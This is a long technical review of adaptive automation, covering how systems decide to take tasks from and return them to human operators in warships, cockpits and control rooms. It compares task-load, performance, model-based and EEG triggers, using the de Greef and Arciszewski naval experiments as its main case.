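# Adaptive automation that takes over tasks when operator workload rises

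## What adaptive automation is and the problem it was meant to solve

In adaptive automation, the system itself changes how tasks are divided between people and machines while the work is going on. In the usual design, the machine takes over some of the operator's tasks when it detects signs that the operator has too much to do, and gives them back when the workload falls. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1970s, at first for aircraft cockpits and later for warships and nuclear control rooms.

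An operator in a warship's command centre watches a screen that shows nearby aircraft and ships as tracks. A track is the system's record of one detected object, which the software builds by combining sensor readings over time. For each track, the operator has to identify the type of craft, decide whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, judge how dangerous it is and, if necessary, engage it with weapons. Labelled tracks still need watching, because a change of height or speed may mean that the label is wrong. With nine tracks, only one of them behaving in a hostile way, the job is easy and perhaps dull. If the number climbs to 19 and then to 34, with 16 hostile, the operator at some point falls behind and new tracks go unexamined. An adaptive system would detect the rise and start identifying some of the tracks itself, then return that work to the operator when the number fell again.

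The numbers come from three separate scenarios in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski. Eighteen university students each operated a simplified version of a ship's workstation, and their ratings of their own workload rose from each scenario to the next.

Deciding who identifies the tracks is part of function allocation, the division of a system's tasks between people and machines. At nine tracks, the software on this ship might assemble the tracks and leave everything else to the operator. Designers long made such choices with the help of a list, published by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, of what people do better (judgement, improvisation and inductive reasoning) and what machines do better (speed, repetition and doing many things at once). In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by US Nuclear Regulatory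 Commission staff that has not been peer reviewed, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) doubt that the list can still settle many of these choices. Machines now match or beat people at some tasks that once looked uniquely human, and where either could do the job, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

Task load is the demand a situation creates, regardless of who the operator is. Thirty-four tracks, 16 of them hostile, create a heavier task load than nine tracks with one hostile. Operator workload is that demand relative to what a particular operator can handle at the time. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that skill and training raise capacity and fatigue lowers it, so the same 34 tracks might keep a rested officer busy and overwhelm a tired one. Counting tracks therefore measures task load but gives only a rough estimate of workload. A surge is a period in which task load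 rises above what the operator can handle well.

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. On the ship, this might mean seeing a new track at low altitude, realising that it is outside the normal air lanes, and expecting it to come within weapon range in two minutes. An operator can lose this awareness by having no time to look at the track, or by not looking because the machine has already labelled it and checking seems unnecessary.

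The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much control the operator keeps. Sheridan and Verplank devised the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. In the version reproduced in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the computer gives no help at level 1, carries out its own suggestion if the human approves at level 5, allows the human a limited time to veto at level 6, and acts without regard to the human at level 10. De Greef and Arciszewski use four levels. At the first, the operator can press a key to see the machine's assessment of a track. At the second, the machine points out where its assessment differs from the operator's. At the third, it acts on its own assessment but alerts the operator, who can intervene. At the fourth, it takes over the task entirely.

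### Why a fixed division fails in both directions

If designers leave identification to the operator at all times, the system works with nine tracks but fails with 34. According to *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024), people have recognized since the 1950s that flying an aircraft can also demand more mental capacity than a person has.

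For a time, the aviation industry favoured automating as much as possible. Inagaki, following the engineer William Rouse, calls this "leftover" allocation because people get whatever tasks the machines cannot do. These tasks usually include watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process plants, found the problem in those remaining tasks. An operator who takes over from a failed automatic system needs manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to diagnose the fault, but physical skills decay without use. She cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. Years of monitoring an automatic system can make an experienced operator perform more like an inexperienced one, and the loss of skill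 is first tested when something has already failed.

Lost skill is one part of what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people perform worse when they have to take back control from automation. *Adaptive Automation*, a report by O'Hara and Higgins (2020) for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the other parts. People who trust the machine become complacent and less vigilant. They no longer get the feedback that comes with doing a task by hand, and their understanding of the situation becomes outdated. On our ship, an operator who had let the machine identify every track for six months would struggle to identify 34 of them by hand after a software fault.

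O'Hara and Higgins mainly illustrate the problem with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed sensors failed in cruise, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude in turbulence. All 228 people on board died. According to the official investigation, the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information. Drawing on the accident report, O'Hara and Higgins identify unfamiliarity at the moment of manual control and the failure to regain awareness as key factors. The accident shows how quickly a crew can go from having almost nothing to do to having too much, although a single accident with several causes cannot show how common the problem is.

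In a fixed system, manual work overloads people during a surge, and full automation leaves them inattentive, out of practice and slow to recover. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, explored intermediate levels, at which people and computer share control, as a way to keep operators involved. But a fixed intermediate level is the same at nine tracks as at 34, so it may give the operator too much to do in one case and too little in the other.

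### Rouse's adaptive aiding and the workload band

Adaptive automation changes how tasks are divided between the human and the computer over time. Inagaki traces the idea to a 1974 University of Illinois project, sponsored by the US Air Force, on artificial intelligence for cockpits. The investigators mainly wanted to get the technology working, but they came across situations in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action and the two conflicted. They then had to decide who should do what, and Fitts's list gave them little help. Rouse later recalled that they resolved the problem by realizing that either the human or the computer could do many of the tasks acceptably, so there was no need to assign those tasks permanently to either.

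By 1988 Rouse had named the approach adaptive aiding and defined it. The machine should help "only at those points in time when human performance needs support" to meet the requirements of the operation. Prinzel (2003), in the NASA memorandum *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, lists Rouse's criteria for it. The level of aid should rise when performance would otherwise become unacceptable. The aid should become simpler to use as demands grow, since a busy pilot has no time to work through menus. The aid will also quite often have to start the change itself. Rouse reasoned that a person with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

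De Greef and Arciszewski, drawing on 1995 work by Endsley and Kiris, later described the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a "proper" band, neither too high nor too low. Rouse had already proposed in 1977 to hold workload near some optimal level. Under the 1988 definition, the system only has to help when performance needs support. Keeping workload within a band also requires it to detect when the operator has too little to do and hand tasks back for that reason alone. Otherwise, it could take over tasks during a surge in workload and then keep them, which would bring back the out-of-the-loop problem.

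De Greef and Arciszewski compare adaptive automation to adaptive control in engineering. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, so its controller keeps adjusting the fuel flow to hold the same speed. In adaptive automation, the operator's condition changes instead, and the system adjusts the share of tasks that the machine handles. The comparison makes adaptive automation seem a little more precise than it is. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's weight from the fuel it has burned, but nobody has an equally direct measure of how much more work an operator can take on. De Greef and Arciszewski concede that workload is hard to define and that no single measure of it is likely to be enough.

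Adaptive automation depends on a trigger, the signal and rule that determine when the system changes the division of tasks. The signal may be the number of tracks, a decline in the operator's performance, or a bodily measure such as heart rate. A takeover occurs when the trigger moves a task from the operator to the machine, and a handback occurs when the task returns to the operator.

Supporters hoped adaptive automation would steady workload, improve awareness and vigilance, and preserve manual skills. Prinzel repeats these hopes but also notes that Wiener in 1989, and Billings and Woods in 1994, had warned of dangers in the approach.

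### What does not count as adaptive

Many systems change the division of tasks during operation without being adaptive, as airliners do on every flight. Inagaki describes pilots who steer by hand at takeoff, give control of height to the automation in the climb, hand over both height and direction in the cruise, and take back one of them for the descent. Designers who had to fix the allocation of those two functions for the whole flight would have four options, and he considers none of them practical.

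In such a flight the automation is adaptable, meaning that its operators, the pilots, change the division of tasks during operation. On the warship, an operator uses adaptable automation when they see the screen filling up and press a key to give the machine all the neutral tracks. The operator controls the division of tasks but must find time to change it. De Greef and Arciszewski expect that an operator who already has too much to do would very likely neglect this extra job, and Vogl and colleagues raise the same difficulty for pilots.

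Fixed automation keeps the division of tasks that its designers chose. Vogl and colleagues call it static, and they include systems with modes that people can switch on or off, such as an ordinary autopilot, because nothing in these systems responds to changes in workload or performance. A mode that the crew switches on in advance is best thought of as preset automation. If our operator turns on automatic identification before the ship enters a dangerous strait, the machine will identify tracks in the same way whether nine appear or 34.

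Usage of "adaptive" and "adaptable" varies. O'Hara and Higgins count an operator's command as one kind of trigger for adaptive automation, so their definition includes adaptable systems. However, they exclude the ordinary choice between manual and automatic control in nuclear plants, because the operator's condition, such as high workload, is not typically the reason for the switch. There is a practical reason to keep the two terms separate. With an adaptable system, a person judges when to give the machine a task, whereas an adaptive system takes it over according to a rule, and people may learn of the change only afterwards.

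The US Navy's air-defence system Aegis is a borderline case of adaptive automation. Inagaki describes three modes. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special", the machine prepares the weapons but a person must press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the ship defends itself without human intervention, because there may be too little time for a person to complete the required actions. Inagaki presents Aegis as an example of adaptive automation, with a small set of rules that determines how the system operates in combat. But by Vogl and colleagues' test, a mode that a crew selects would be static.

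The two readings can be reconciled by looking at what changes the division of tasks during the fight. If the captain expects an attack and orders the fully automated mode at dawn, the division of tasks stays the same for every missile that arrives that day. The automation is therefore preset, however fast and independent it is. Suppose instead that the ship is in "automatic special" and a rule shifts it to fully automated when an incoming missile crosses a certain range. This is adaptive automation because the system itself changes the division, even though people wrote the rule long before. Both cases end at the same level of automation. Such a rule also need not measure anything about the operator. Inagaki explains that triggers based on critical events rest on the assumption that workload may become unacceptable when the event occurs, which could be true of some operators but not others.

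The worry in military use is that adaptive automation may remove human judgement when it is most needed. An operator's task load peaks during an attack, which is also when an enemy has most reason to deceive the ship's sensors and the software that classifies tracks.

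## Triggers based on task load and operator performance

A critical-event trigger changes the division of tasks when an event that designers or commanders named in advance occurs. For example, a ship may shift to fully automated defence when a missile crosses a certain range. Other triggers rely on the task load, the operator's performance, or a model of how the operator thinks. Each of them can start a takeover too early, too late or for the wrong reason.

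### Critical events

*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes three versions of the critical-event trigger, taken from earlier work by Barnes and Grossman. Under emergency logic, the machine acts without the pilot, for example when a surface-to-air missile appears within a critical distance. Under executive logic, the machine does all the preparatory steps but leaves the final decision to the pilot. Under automated display logic, the machine handles the less important displays so that the pilot can concentrate on the event.

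In de Greef and Arciszewski's naval system, critical events act as a safety net for individual tracks that the operator has missed or put off. The trigger depends on the time left to act, which on a ship usually translates into distance. It fires if a hostile missile reaches a set distance and the crew has not engaged it, or if a track comes within the "identification safety range" and is still unidentified. A weapon's minimum range, inside which the crew can no longer use it, can serve as another boundary.

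Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the ship needs 20 seconds to engage a missile flying at 300 metres a second. The automation must then take over by the time the missile is 6 kilometres away. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second would still be a minute away at that distance, and the operator might have time to deal with it. If the same boundary applied to both, the automation would take over the aircraft sooner than necessary.

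A critical-event trigger fires as soon as the sensors register the event, even if the operator is not yet struggling. But because it does not measure workload, it could stay inactive while an officer fell behind on 34 tracks, if none of them crossed a boundary. De Greef and Arciszewski's system is less likely to make the opposite error of taking work from an officer who is coping well, because its trigger fires only when the crew has failed to act.

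Parasuraman and colleagues write that the designers of Aegis kept its set of rules small so that the people planning an operation could understand the consequences. They warn that even these rules might interact in unforeseen ways in a complex situation.

The case for using critical events as triggers is strongest when a person has no time to respond. In *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014) reviewed the experimental literature to see which triggers might suit the control rooms of new nuclear reactors. They cite an experiment by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in which takeovers triggered by critical events improved performance during severe accidents. They recommend such triggers for time-critical situations, combined with other triggers if necessary.

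### Task load

A second approach is to measure task load, which on a warship can be as simple as counting tracks. To turn the count into a trigger, the designer needs an estimate of how long each track takes to handle and a limit on how busy the operator should be. De Greef and Arciszewski mention a common planning assumption that people should not be occupied for more than 70 to 80 percent of the available time.

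Suppose every track needs 12 seconds of the operator's attention every five minutes. This figure is invented, but the numbers of tracks come from the three student scenarios.

| Tracks | Seconds of work per 5 minutes | Share of operator's time | Operator's tracks at an 80 percent ceiling | Machine's tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 108 | 36 percent | 9 | 0 |
| 19 | 228 | 76 percent | 19 | 0 |
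| 34 | 408 | 136 percent | 20 | 14 |

At 34 tracks, the operator would need to do 408 seconds of work every 300 seconds. An 80 percent ceiling allows 240 seconds of work, enough for 20 tracks, so the machine has to take the other 14. A 70 percent ceiling allows 210 seconds, enough for 17 tracks, and leaves 17 for the machine. Both ceilings are ordinary planning figures, but the lower one shifts three more tracks from the operator to the machine.

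Handling time matters even more. If the 16 hostile tracks each took 24 seconds instead of 12, the total would rise from 408 seconds to 600, or 200 percent of the time available. In their 240 seconds, the operator could then handle 20 easy tracks or only ten hostile ones, so the number of tracks the machine must take over depends on which ones it takes.

A system can measure task load immediately and can even forecast it. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, proposed projecting each track's current course a few minutes ahead. Crews often divide the area around a ship into sectors, each with its own operator, so the system could count the tracks likely to enter a sector and prepare for a surge. Attacking aircraft have good reason to turn, however, which would make the forecast wrong.

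The same count can also show when the surge is over. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) observe in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* that earlier discussions of triggers focused on what starts a change in the automation and gave less attention to how long it should last and what should end it.

A load trigger errs because it ignores differences between operators. Parasuraman and colleagues object that automation designed around the demands on an average pilot wastes the skill of a superior one, who has spare capacity. The 12-second estimate has the same problem. An experienced officer might need eight seconds per track and manage 30 tracks within the 80 percent ceiling, while a tired one might need 20 seconds and manage only 12.

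### Operator performance

Performance triggers measure how well the operator is doing, on the assumption that a decline indicates high workload. In laboratory studies, experimenters often add a secondary task and measure performance on that. If a person monitoring a simulated process also has to watch a gauge and begins to miss its movements, the main task is probably using up their attention. De Greef and Arciszewski consider an artificial extra task unworkable in real operations, so their measure has to come from the work itself.

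Their 2007 paper shows how this might be done. The ship's combat management system, the software that assembles the tracks and supports the crew, keeps its own assessment of each track alongside the officer's. When new evidence makes the two differ, the system signals the officer and times how long they take to reply with their own view of the track. During a learning phase, it calculates the officer's average reply time and the standard error, a measure of how precise that average is. A reply slower than the average plus one standard error triggers more help from the machine.

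De Greef and Arciszewski applied this rule to recordings from an earlier trial of a naval workstation, in which the automation could not take over tasks. One warfare officer's average reply time was 32.9 seconds, with a standard error of 3 seconds, giving a threshold of 35.9 seconds. In one scenario lasting about 25 minutes, the officer received 21 signals. Seven replies were slower than the band around the average, twelve were faster, and two fell inside it. More than seven minutes once passed without a signal, during which a trigger based on replies would have had nothing to measure.

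The threshold also seems too sensitive. Individual reply times vary much more than their average does, so a limit set one standard error above the average will count many ordinary slow replies as overload. A third of this officer's replies exceeded it. The authors had calculated the average from three scenarios, including this one, so this was not an independent test. They concluded that the model might be useful occasionally but needed more information.

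Performance triggers tend to be late because the system has to wait for performance to fall. Le Blanc and Oxstrand note that help can therefore begin after the operator needed it. They also see a difficulty in highly automated control rooms, where an operator who mainly supervises may go for long periods without doing anything a machine could score.

*Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision Making* describes a trigger based on the quality of a controller's decisions. It is intended to bring in help before workload rises, presumably because a poor decision creates more work later. In an experiment with human participants, the support improved efficiency and safety compared with manual control. However, the machine needs a standard for judging decisions. This is easier to supply in air traffic control, where aircraft normally identify themselves and follow instructions,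 than in a battle.

### Models of operator cognition

Parasuraman and colleagues describe several kinds of models that can be used in place of measurements of the operator. One is Walden and Rouse's queueing model, in which the pilot is like a single clerk serving a line of customers. The customers are events in the aircraft's subsystems that need attention, and flying the aircraft can interrupt their service. A designer who knows how often events arrive and how long each takes can use the model to predict how long they will wait. Walden and Rouse tested it in a flight simulation and found that pilots spent longer on each event when they had to fly by hand, but that a more difficult flight path did not increase this time further.

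Other models consider the kind of work as well as its amount. Under Wickens's multiple-resource theory, two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resource. An officer watching a map can probably listen to a radio report more easily than read a written one. A trigger based on this theory would respond when two visual tasks conflict, even if the total amount of work were modest. Intent models, by contrast, compare a pilot's actions with stored plans to infer what the pilot is trying to do and where help would be useful.

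In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) started with a simulated driver that perceives, decides and acts in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. They used an algorithm to learn a much simpler model, with 13 states, from the simulated driver's behaviour, and then used this model to design a controller for a car following another. The controller looks one or two steps ahead. It gives the driver a hint if the chosen acceleration would bring the cars somewhat too close, and brakes if the danger is greater. They tested it only in simulation, with no human driver. They acknowledge that human cognitive states are largely unobservable and that a practical controller would have to infer them from indirect and often weak signs.

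Models can predict trouble before it occurs, and designers can build them into a system without attaching anything to the operator. Their predictions are wrong when the operator does not behave as the theory assumes. Le Blanc and Oxstrand point out that a trigger based only on a model may not respond to the operator's actual workload at the time.

Drawing on Barrett and Donnell, Parasuraman and colleagues warn that in combat an adversary will use deception and new technology to make the environment unpredictable. They relay the argument that human reasoning handles such situations better than expert systems that deduce conclusions from fixed rules. The argument dates from 1989 and concerned the expert systems of the time, so it cannot establish that people still reason better than current software. It is still a reason to doubt any model that designers have tuned on past situations, because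 an enemy can deliberately create new situations.

### The Dutch naval model

De Greef and Arciszewski combined several of these approaches in a hybrid trigger that estimates the load the situation creates and measures how the operator is responding. The safety net for critical events operates separately.

For cognitive task load, they adapted a model that Neerincx published in 2003. The first of its three factors, time occupied, is the percentage of available time the operator spends working. They assume that it rises in proportion to the number of tracks, as in the 12-second example.

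The second factor, task-set switches, covers the effort of shifting attention from one thing to another. An officer who stops classifying aircraft to fire a weapon has to recall a different procedure and look for different information. Moving between tracks within the same task is also a switch, though probably an easier one, but even easy switches add up. If the operator with 20 tracks needed three seconds to refocus on each, the work would grow from 240 seconds to 300 and fill the five minutes.

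The third factor, level of information processing, reflects how hard the operator has to think. Neerincx took the scale from Rasmussen, who distinguished practised skill, applying known rules, and the most demanding level, reasoning from knowledge when no rule fits. On the ship, difficulty depends mainly on a track's identity. A friendly or neutral aircraft needs little thought. For an unknown aircraft, the operator has to look for clues and return to it repeatedly. For a hostile one, the operator has to judge whether it intends to attack, since in many operations it will not.

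The three factors form the axes of a cube. Overload lies near the corner where all three are high, underload near the opposite corner, and the best workload in between. The system places an operator in the cube by counting the tracks, the different objects, and the tracks that are unknown, suspect or hostile. These inputs all describe the situation, although De Greef and Arciszewski call this a model of operator cognition. They leave the weights of the different kinds of switch and track as unspecified constants, so anyone building the trigger would have to estimate them.

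The performance measure compares the operator's picture with the machine's, both of which the system stores. The machine continuously assesses every track, including those for which the operator is responsible. For example, if a track that the operator labelled neutral ten minutes ago leaves its air lane and descends, the machine changes its label to suspect and signals the difference. An operator who is keeping up will look at the track and reply, but if the operator falls behind, differences will accumulate on the screen.

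The system uses this to calculate the number of differences between the pictures, which De Greef and Arciszewski call skew, and the officer's average reaction time to the signals. They treat growing skew or slower reactions as a decline in performance. They found each measure too unreliable alone, because significant events are infrequent and reaction times vary widely.

They combine load and performance because each measure covers gaps in the other. A jump from 19 to 34 tracks changes the load measure immediately, whereas the officer's reactions may not slow for several minutes. Slower reactions with only nine tracks suggest a problem, perhaps fatigue or distraction, that a track count would miss. In their account, performance helps to time the support, while the load estimate shows how much work to expect shortly and what kind of help would address the cause. O'Hara and Higgins report a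 similar argument for hybrid triggers from Parasuraman and others, who expected a combination to be less vulnerable to the errors of any single trigger.

Hybrid triggers can also combine other signals. In *Adaptive automation and cue invocation*, Park, Trafton and colleagues (2013) studied one that combined critical events with the operator's eye movements.

### What the two naval experiments found

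Experiment I tested task load. The 18 students had to classify and identify every aircraft and ship within 38 nautical miles and use weapons against any that dived toward their own ship. Every 100 seconds they rated their workload from one to five. A recording failure left 17 sets of ratings, which showed a statistically significant rise in workload from each scenario to the next.

This supports the use of track counts as a measure of load, at least for novices and large differences. But the number of hostile tracks rose with the total, from one to seven and then 16, so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra workload came from more tracks and how much from harder ones. A designer would need to know this to set the weights in the model. The experiment also measured only how busy the students felt and did not test a trigger.

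The participants in Experiment II were four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. Each worked alone at a realistic workstation connected to a simulated ship and also directed a helicopter. After a day of instruction and training, they went through scenarios of about 20 minutes. Some scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, while others involved smuggling and a possible terrorist attack. The experiment was mainly meant to compare adaptive with non-adaptive operation, but de Greef and Arciszewski used only the non-adaptive runs to examine the trigger model.

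The smuggling scenarios contained a larger share of ambiguous tracks, and participants performed worse in them. More tracks waited for a first look, more signals awaited attention, and participants took longer to respond to signals about identity. The researchers divided each run into 16 time slots, and the difference in signals was concentrated in the first three, when the scenarios also differed most in ambiguity. The hybrid's load and performance measures moved together, which is encouraging for that approach.

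However, the workload ratings that participants gave every 80 seconds did not differ significantly between the two kinds of scenario. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 31 percent of the time if both kinds felt equally demanding.

De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their workload comfortable by doing less. The participants concentrated on a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of leaving more distant tracks unidentified. One admitted that he should have rated his workload at five for much of the time, since he had not finished the work. Saving effort like this may be sensible on a real ship, where a watch lasts eight hours and nobody knows how long a busy period will continue. But an operator can then feel fine while the unfinished work grows, and De Greef and Arciszewski conclude that a trigger should not rely on human indicators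 of workload alone.

In the harder scenarios, officers also left more signals unanswered than assistants did. Assistants train to build a complete picture of the area, while officers train to handle the difficult cases and would normally leave the easy ones to an assistant, who was absent here. The same number of unanswered signals might therefore mean that an assistant is overloaded but that an officer is deliberately prioritising. A trigger with one threshold for both would tend to take work from officers who were prioritising as the navy had trained them to.

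De Greef and Arciszewski conclude that the hybrid model can trigger adaptive automation, but their results are too weak to support that conclusion. The experiment had only eight participants, and the researchers had not designed it to validate the model. They formed their hypotheses after a first look at the data and then tested them on the same data. They also did not compare the hybrid model with a simpler trigger to see whether it chose better moments for a takeover. The experiments make the model's components plausible, but they do not establish how often it would trigger automation when it should not.

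### When the human and the machine disagree

The performance side of the hybrid depends on how De Greef and Arciszewski interpret disagreement between the operator and the machine. They accept that the two will sometimes differ, but they treat a growing gap between their pictures of the situation as evidence that the operator is falling behind. They write that a significant difference usually means new information has arrived and the operator's view is out of date. This may well be true in peacetime traffic, but they do not consider that the machine's picture could be wrong because someone has deceived it.

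Six hostile aircraft might imitate airliners by keeping to a civil air lane, flying at normal heights and speeds, and transmitting civil identity codes. The machine would label all six neutral, but an officer who had learned from the coastguard that no such flights were due would label them suspect. The system would then detect six differences between its picture and the officer's, exactly as it would if the officer had failed to update six old labels.

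The other measures could make the error worse. The officer may react more slowly to incoming signals while checking the six aircraft, which the system would record as a further decline in performance. If the load estimate uses the officer's labels, the six suspect tracks also raise the level of information processing. All three indicators would then point toward overload and so favor a takeover by the machine that the enemy had deceived. Combining signals protects against independent errors, but these all have the same cause.

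It is just as troublesome if the disguise fools both the officer and the machine, because their pictures will match and the gap will be zero. A small gap shows only that the two pictures match, and both may be wrong.

The operator and the machine can also disagree because they judge the same evidence differently. In Experiment II, the machine's picture contained more unknown and more suspect tracks in the smuggling scenarios than in the conventional ones. In the participants' pictures, only the number of unknown tracks rose. Some of this difference may have come from labels that busy participants had not updated. But the experienced sailors and the software may also have used different thresholds for classifying a track as "suspect" rather than "unknown" when there was little evidence.

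The same difficulty affects any trigger that relies on a machine to assess a person's response. O'Hara and Higgins describe a scheme by Inagaki and Sheridan with two kinds of human error that automation might detect. In an alpha error, the operator does not respond when the situation requires it. In a beta error, the operator makes a response that the machine classifies as inappropriate. If the machine has misclassified an attacker as an airliner, an officer who correctly prepares to engage the attacker will appear to commit a beta error.

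The system could partly separate these cases by using the reply it already collects. A label is probably stale if the officer has not revisited it since new data arrived, whereas one the officer has just reviewed and kept, despite the machine's signal, is a considered disagreement. De Greef and Arciszewski's measure of skew counts both as a decline in performance. Even if it treated them differently, a considered disagreement could still come from a tired officer holding on to a mistake. De Greef and Arciszewski note that real operations lack the "ground truth" against which an experimenter could score an answer, so at the moment of takeover the system has no independent way to tell whether the officer's picture or the machine's is right.

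## Triggers based on physiological signals

A physiological trigger estimates the operator's condition from brain, heart and eye signals. The body produces these signals continuously, even when a warfare officer goes several minutes without doing anything that software can score. Unlike a performance trigger, a physiological trigger can therefore respond without waiting for a slow reply or a mistake. However, many things besides overload can change a person's brain waves or heartbeat.

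### What the signals can reveal

Most of the research uses the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the recording into frequency bands. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) states that an alert person doing a demanding task produces mostly fast beta waves. A less alert person produces more of the slower alpha waves, and a drowsy person produces theta waves, which are slower still.

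EEG can also record the brain's response to a single event, such as a tone. One part of this response, which begins roughly a third of a second after the tone, tends to shrink when another task is taking up attention. However, measuring it on a ship would mean playing tones to a busy officer, the kind of artificial extra task that de Greef and Arciszewski ruled out for real operations.

Researchers generally expect heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, to fall when people concentrate hard. D’Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues (2024) predicted such a fall in *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight*, a study of six US Army helicopter pilots in a simulator. But their abstract reports that it rose, along with their EEG measure, in the high-workload parts of the flights.

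Pupils widen with mental effort, and studies of this effect in the 1960s helped the psychologist Daniel Kahneman develop his theory that attention is a limited resource. But pupils also widen in dim light, so an officer who looks away from a bright screen may appear to be working harder. Gaze direction is easier to interpret. An eye tracker can show that an officer has not looked at a new track, but not whether they took in the tracks they did look at.

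Software can estimate workload from speech using only a microphone. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes software that analyses five seconds of audio at a time. It measures loudness, pitch, how much of the audio contains a voice, and syllables per second, and a neural network turns these into an estimate from 0 to 4. The estimate covers only the workload that comes from talking. If the software detects no voice, it returns zero, so an officer who has fallen silent because 34 tracks take up all their attention gets the same score as one with nothing to do.

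### The NASA engagement index

The best-known EEG trigger uses a simple ratio:

engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Power means the strength of the signal in each band. Later versions multiply the result by 20. If beta power is 8 units and alpha and theta are 10 each, the index is 20 × 8/(10 + 10), or 8. If beta alone rises to 12, the index rises to 12.

Pope, Bartolome and Bogart (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, chose this formula by testing several candidates, each of which used the EEG to switch a task between manual and automatic modes. The change of mode then affected the EEG. The researchers ran this feedback loop in two directions.

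Under negative feedback, the system automates the task when the index rises and returns it to the operator when the index falls. If the index follows engagement, manual work will push it up, the system will automate the task, the operator's engagement will drop, and the system will hand the task back. This should produce stable, frequent switching. Under positive feedback, a high index keeps the task manual and a low index keeps it automatic. Each state then reinforces itself, so switching should become slower and more erratic. An index unrelated to engagement would produce much the same switching pattern under both kinds of feedback.

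Pope and colleagues tested four candidate formulas and three control formulas, and beta/(alpha + theta) came closest to the expected pattern. The test was clever because nobody had to define the right level of engagement in advance. But any signal that reliably rises when people do a task by hand would pass, even one that merely reflected joystick movement. The test also did not assess whether anyone was overloaded.

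The early system responded to whether the index was rising or falling, so it could automate a task because a drowsy operator had become slightly less drowsy. Prinzel and colleagues instead compared the index with each person's average, which they recorded before the experiment while the person sat quietly. Their system updated the index every two seconds, using the latest 20 seconds of EEG.

They then tested whether the timing of the switches mattered, or whether people benefit from any alternation between manual and automatic control. Their 36 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while counting high-pitched tones. For 12 participants, their own EEG determined when the tracking task switched between manual and automatic. Another 12 were "yoked": each received the exact schedule of switches that someone in the first group had produced. The last 12 received a similar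 number of switches at random times.

Negative feedback produced about 69 switches in a 16-minute trial, or one every 14 seconds, compared with 51 under positive feedback. Across both kinds of trial, the average tracking error was 8.6 for people whose own EEG controlled the task, 11.1 for the yoked group and 10.5 for the random group. On a workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the EEG group averaged 64 and the other two groups about 88 each. The EEG group's advantage came from the trials with negative feedback. Since the yoked participants had the same switches and the same amount of automation, this is good evidence that matching the switches to a person's own EEG helped. However, switching every 14 seconds may be tolerable when tracking a drifting circle but probably not when identifying aircraft.

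The benefit did not appear in another experiment with the same index. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, had students do the tracking task while also watching gauges for failures and managing fuel. They analysed data from 36 students, half of them yoked. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks or in their rated workload. However, students whose questionnaire answers suggested that they trusted automation too readily were more aware of the instruments when their own EEG controlled the switching.

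Bailey and colleagues had larger groups than Prinzel and colleagues, so small groups do not easily explain the lack of benefit. Good timing on one simple task may matter less when people have several tasks and can shift their effort between them.

In a second experiment, students could automate the tracking task for ten seconds by pressing the space bar. They rated their workload at 73 out of 100, while partners whose tracking was automated at the same times, without their having to ask, rated theirs at 61. This supports one argument for automatic triggers, which is that deciding when to ask for help adds to the operator's workload.

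### Engagement and overload

A person can be highly engaged without being overloaded. An officer with nine tracks who is closely following one suspicious aircraft might have a high engagement index, and a negative-feedback loop would then automate the task. When engagement drops, the loop returns manual work to the operator. This makes sense if the officer is bored, but if the officer has 34 tracks and has begun to give up, the loop would add to their work.

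Recent work adds to the evidence that the engagement index measures something other than workload. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*) recorded EEG from 29 people while they performed flight-like tasks at three levels of difficulty and while they only monitored automation. The researchers paused the simulation at intervals to ask participants what was happening. The engagement index predicted participants' awareness even after the researchers accounted for workload, task difficulty and performance. Awareness scores during monitoring were about half those during active work, and EEG measures distinguished the two conditions with 76 percent accuracy.

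These results suggest that a high index accompanies good awareness. If so, a system that automates a task whenever the index is high will tend to take the task away from the operator when they understand it best. The index seems better suited to detecting that an operator has drifted out of the loop than to detecting a surge in workload.

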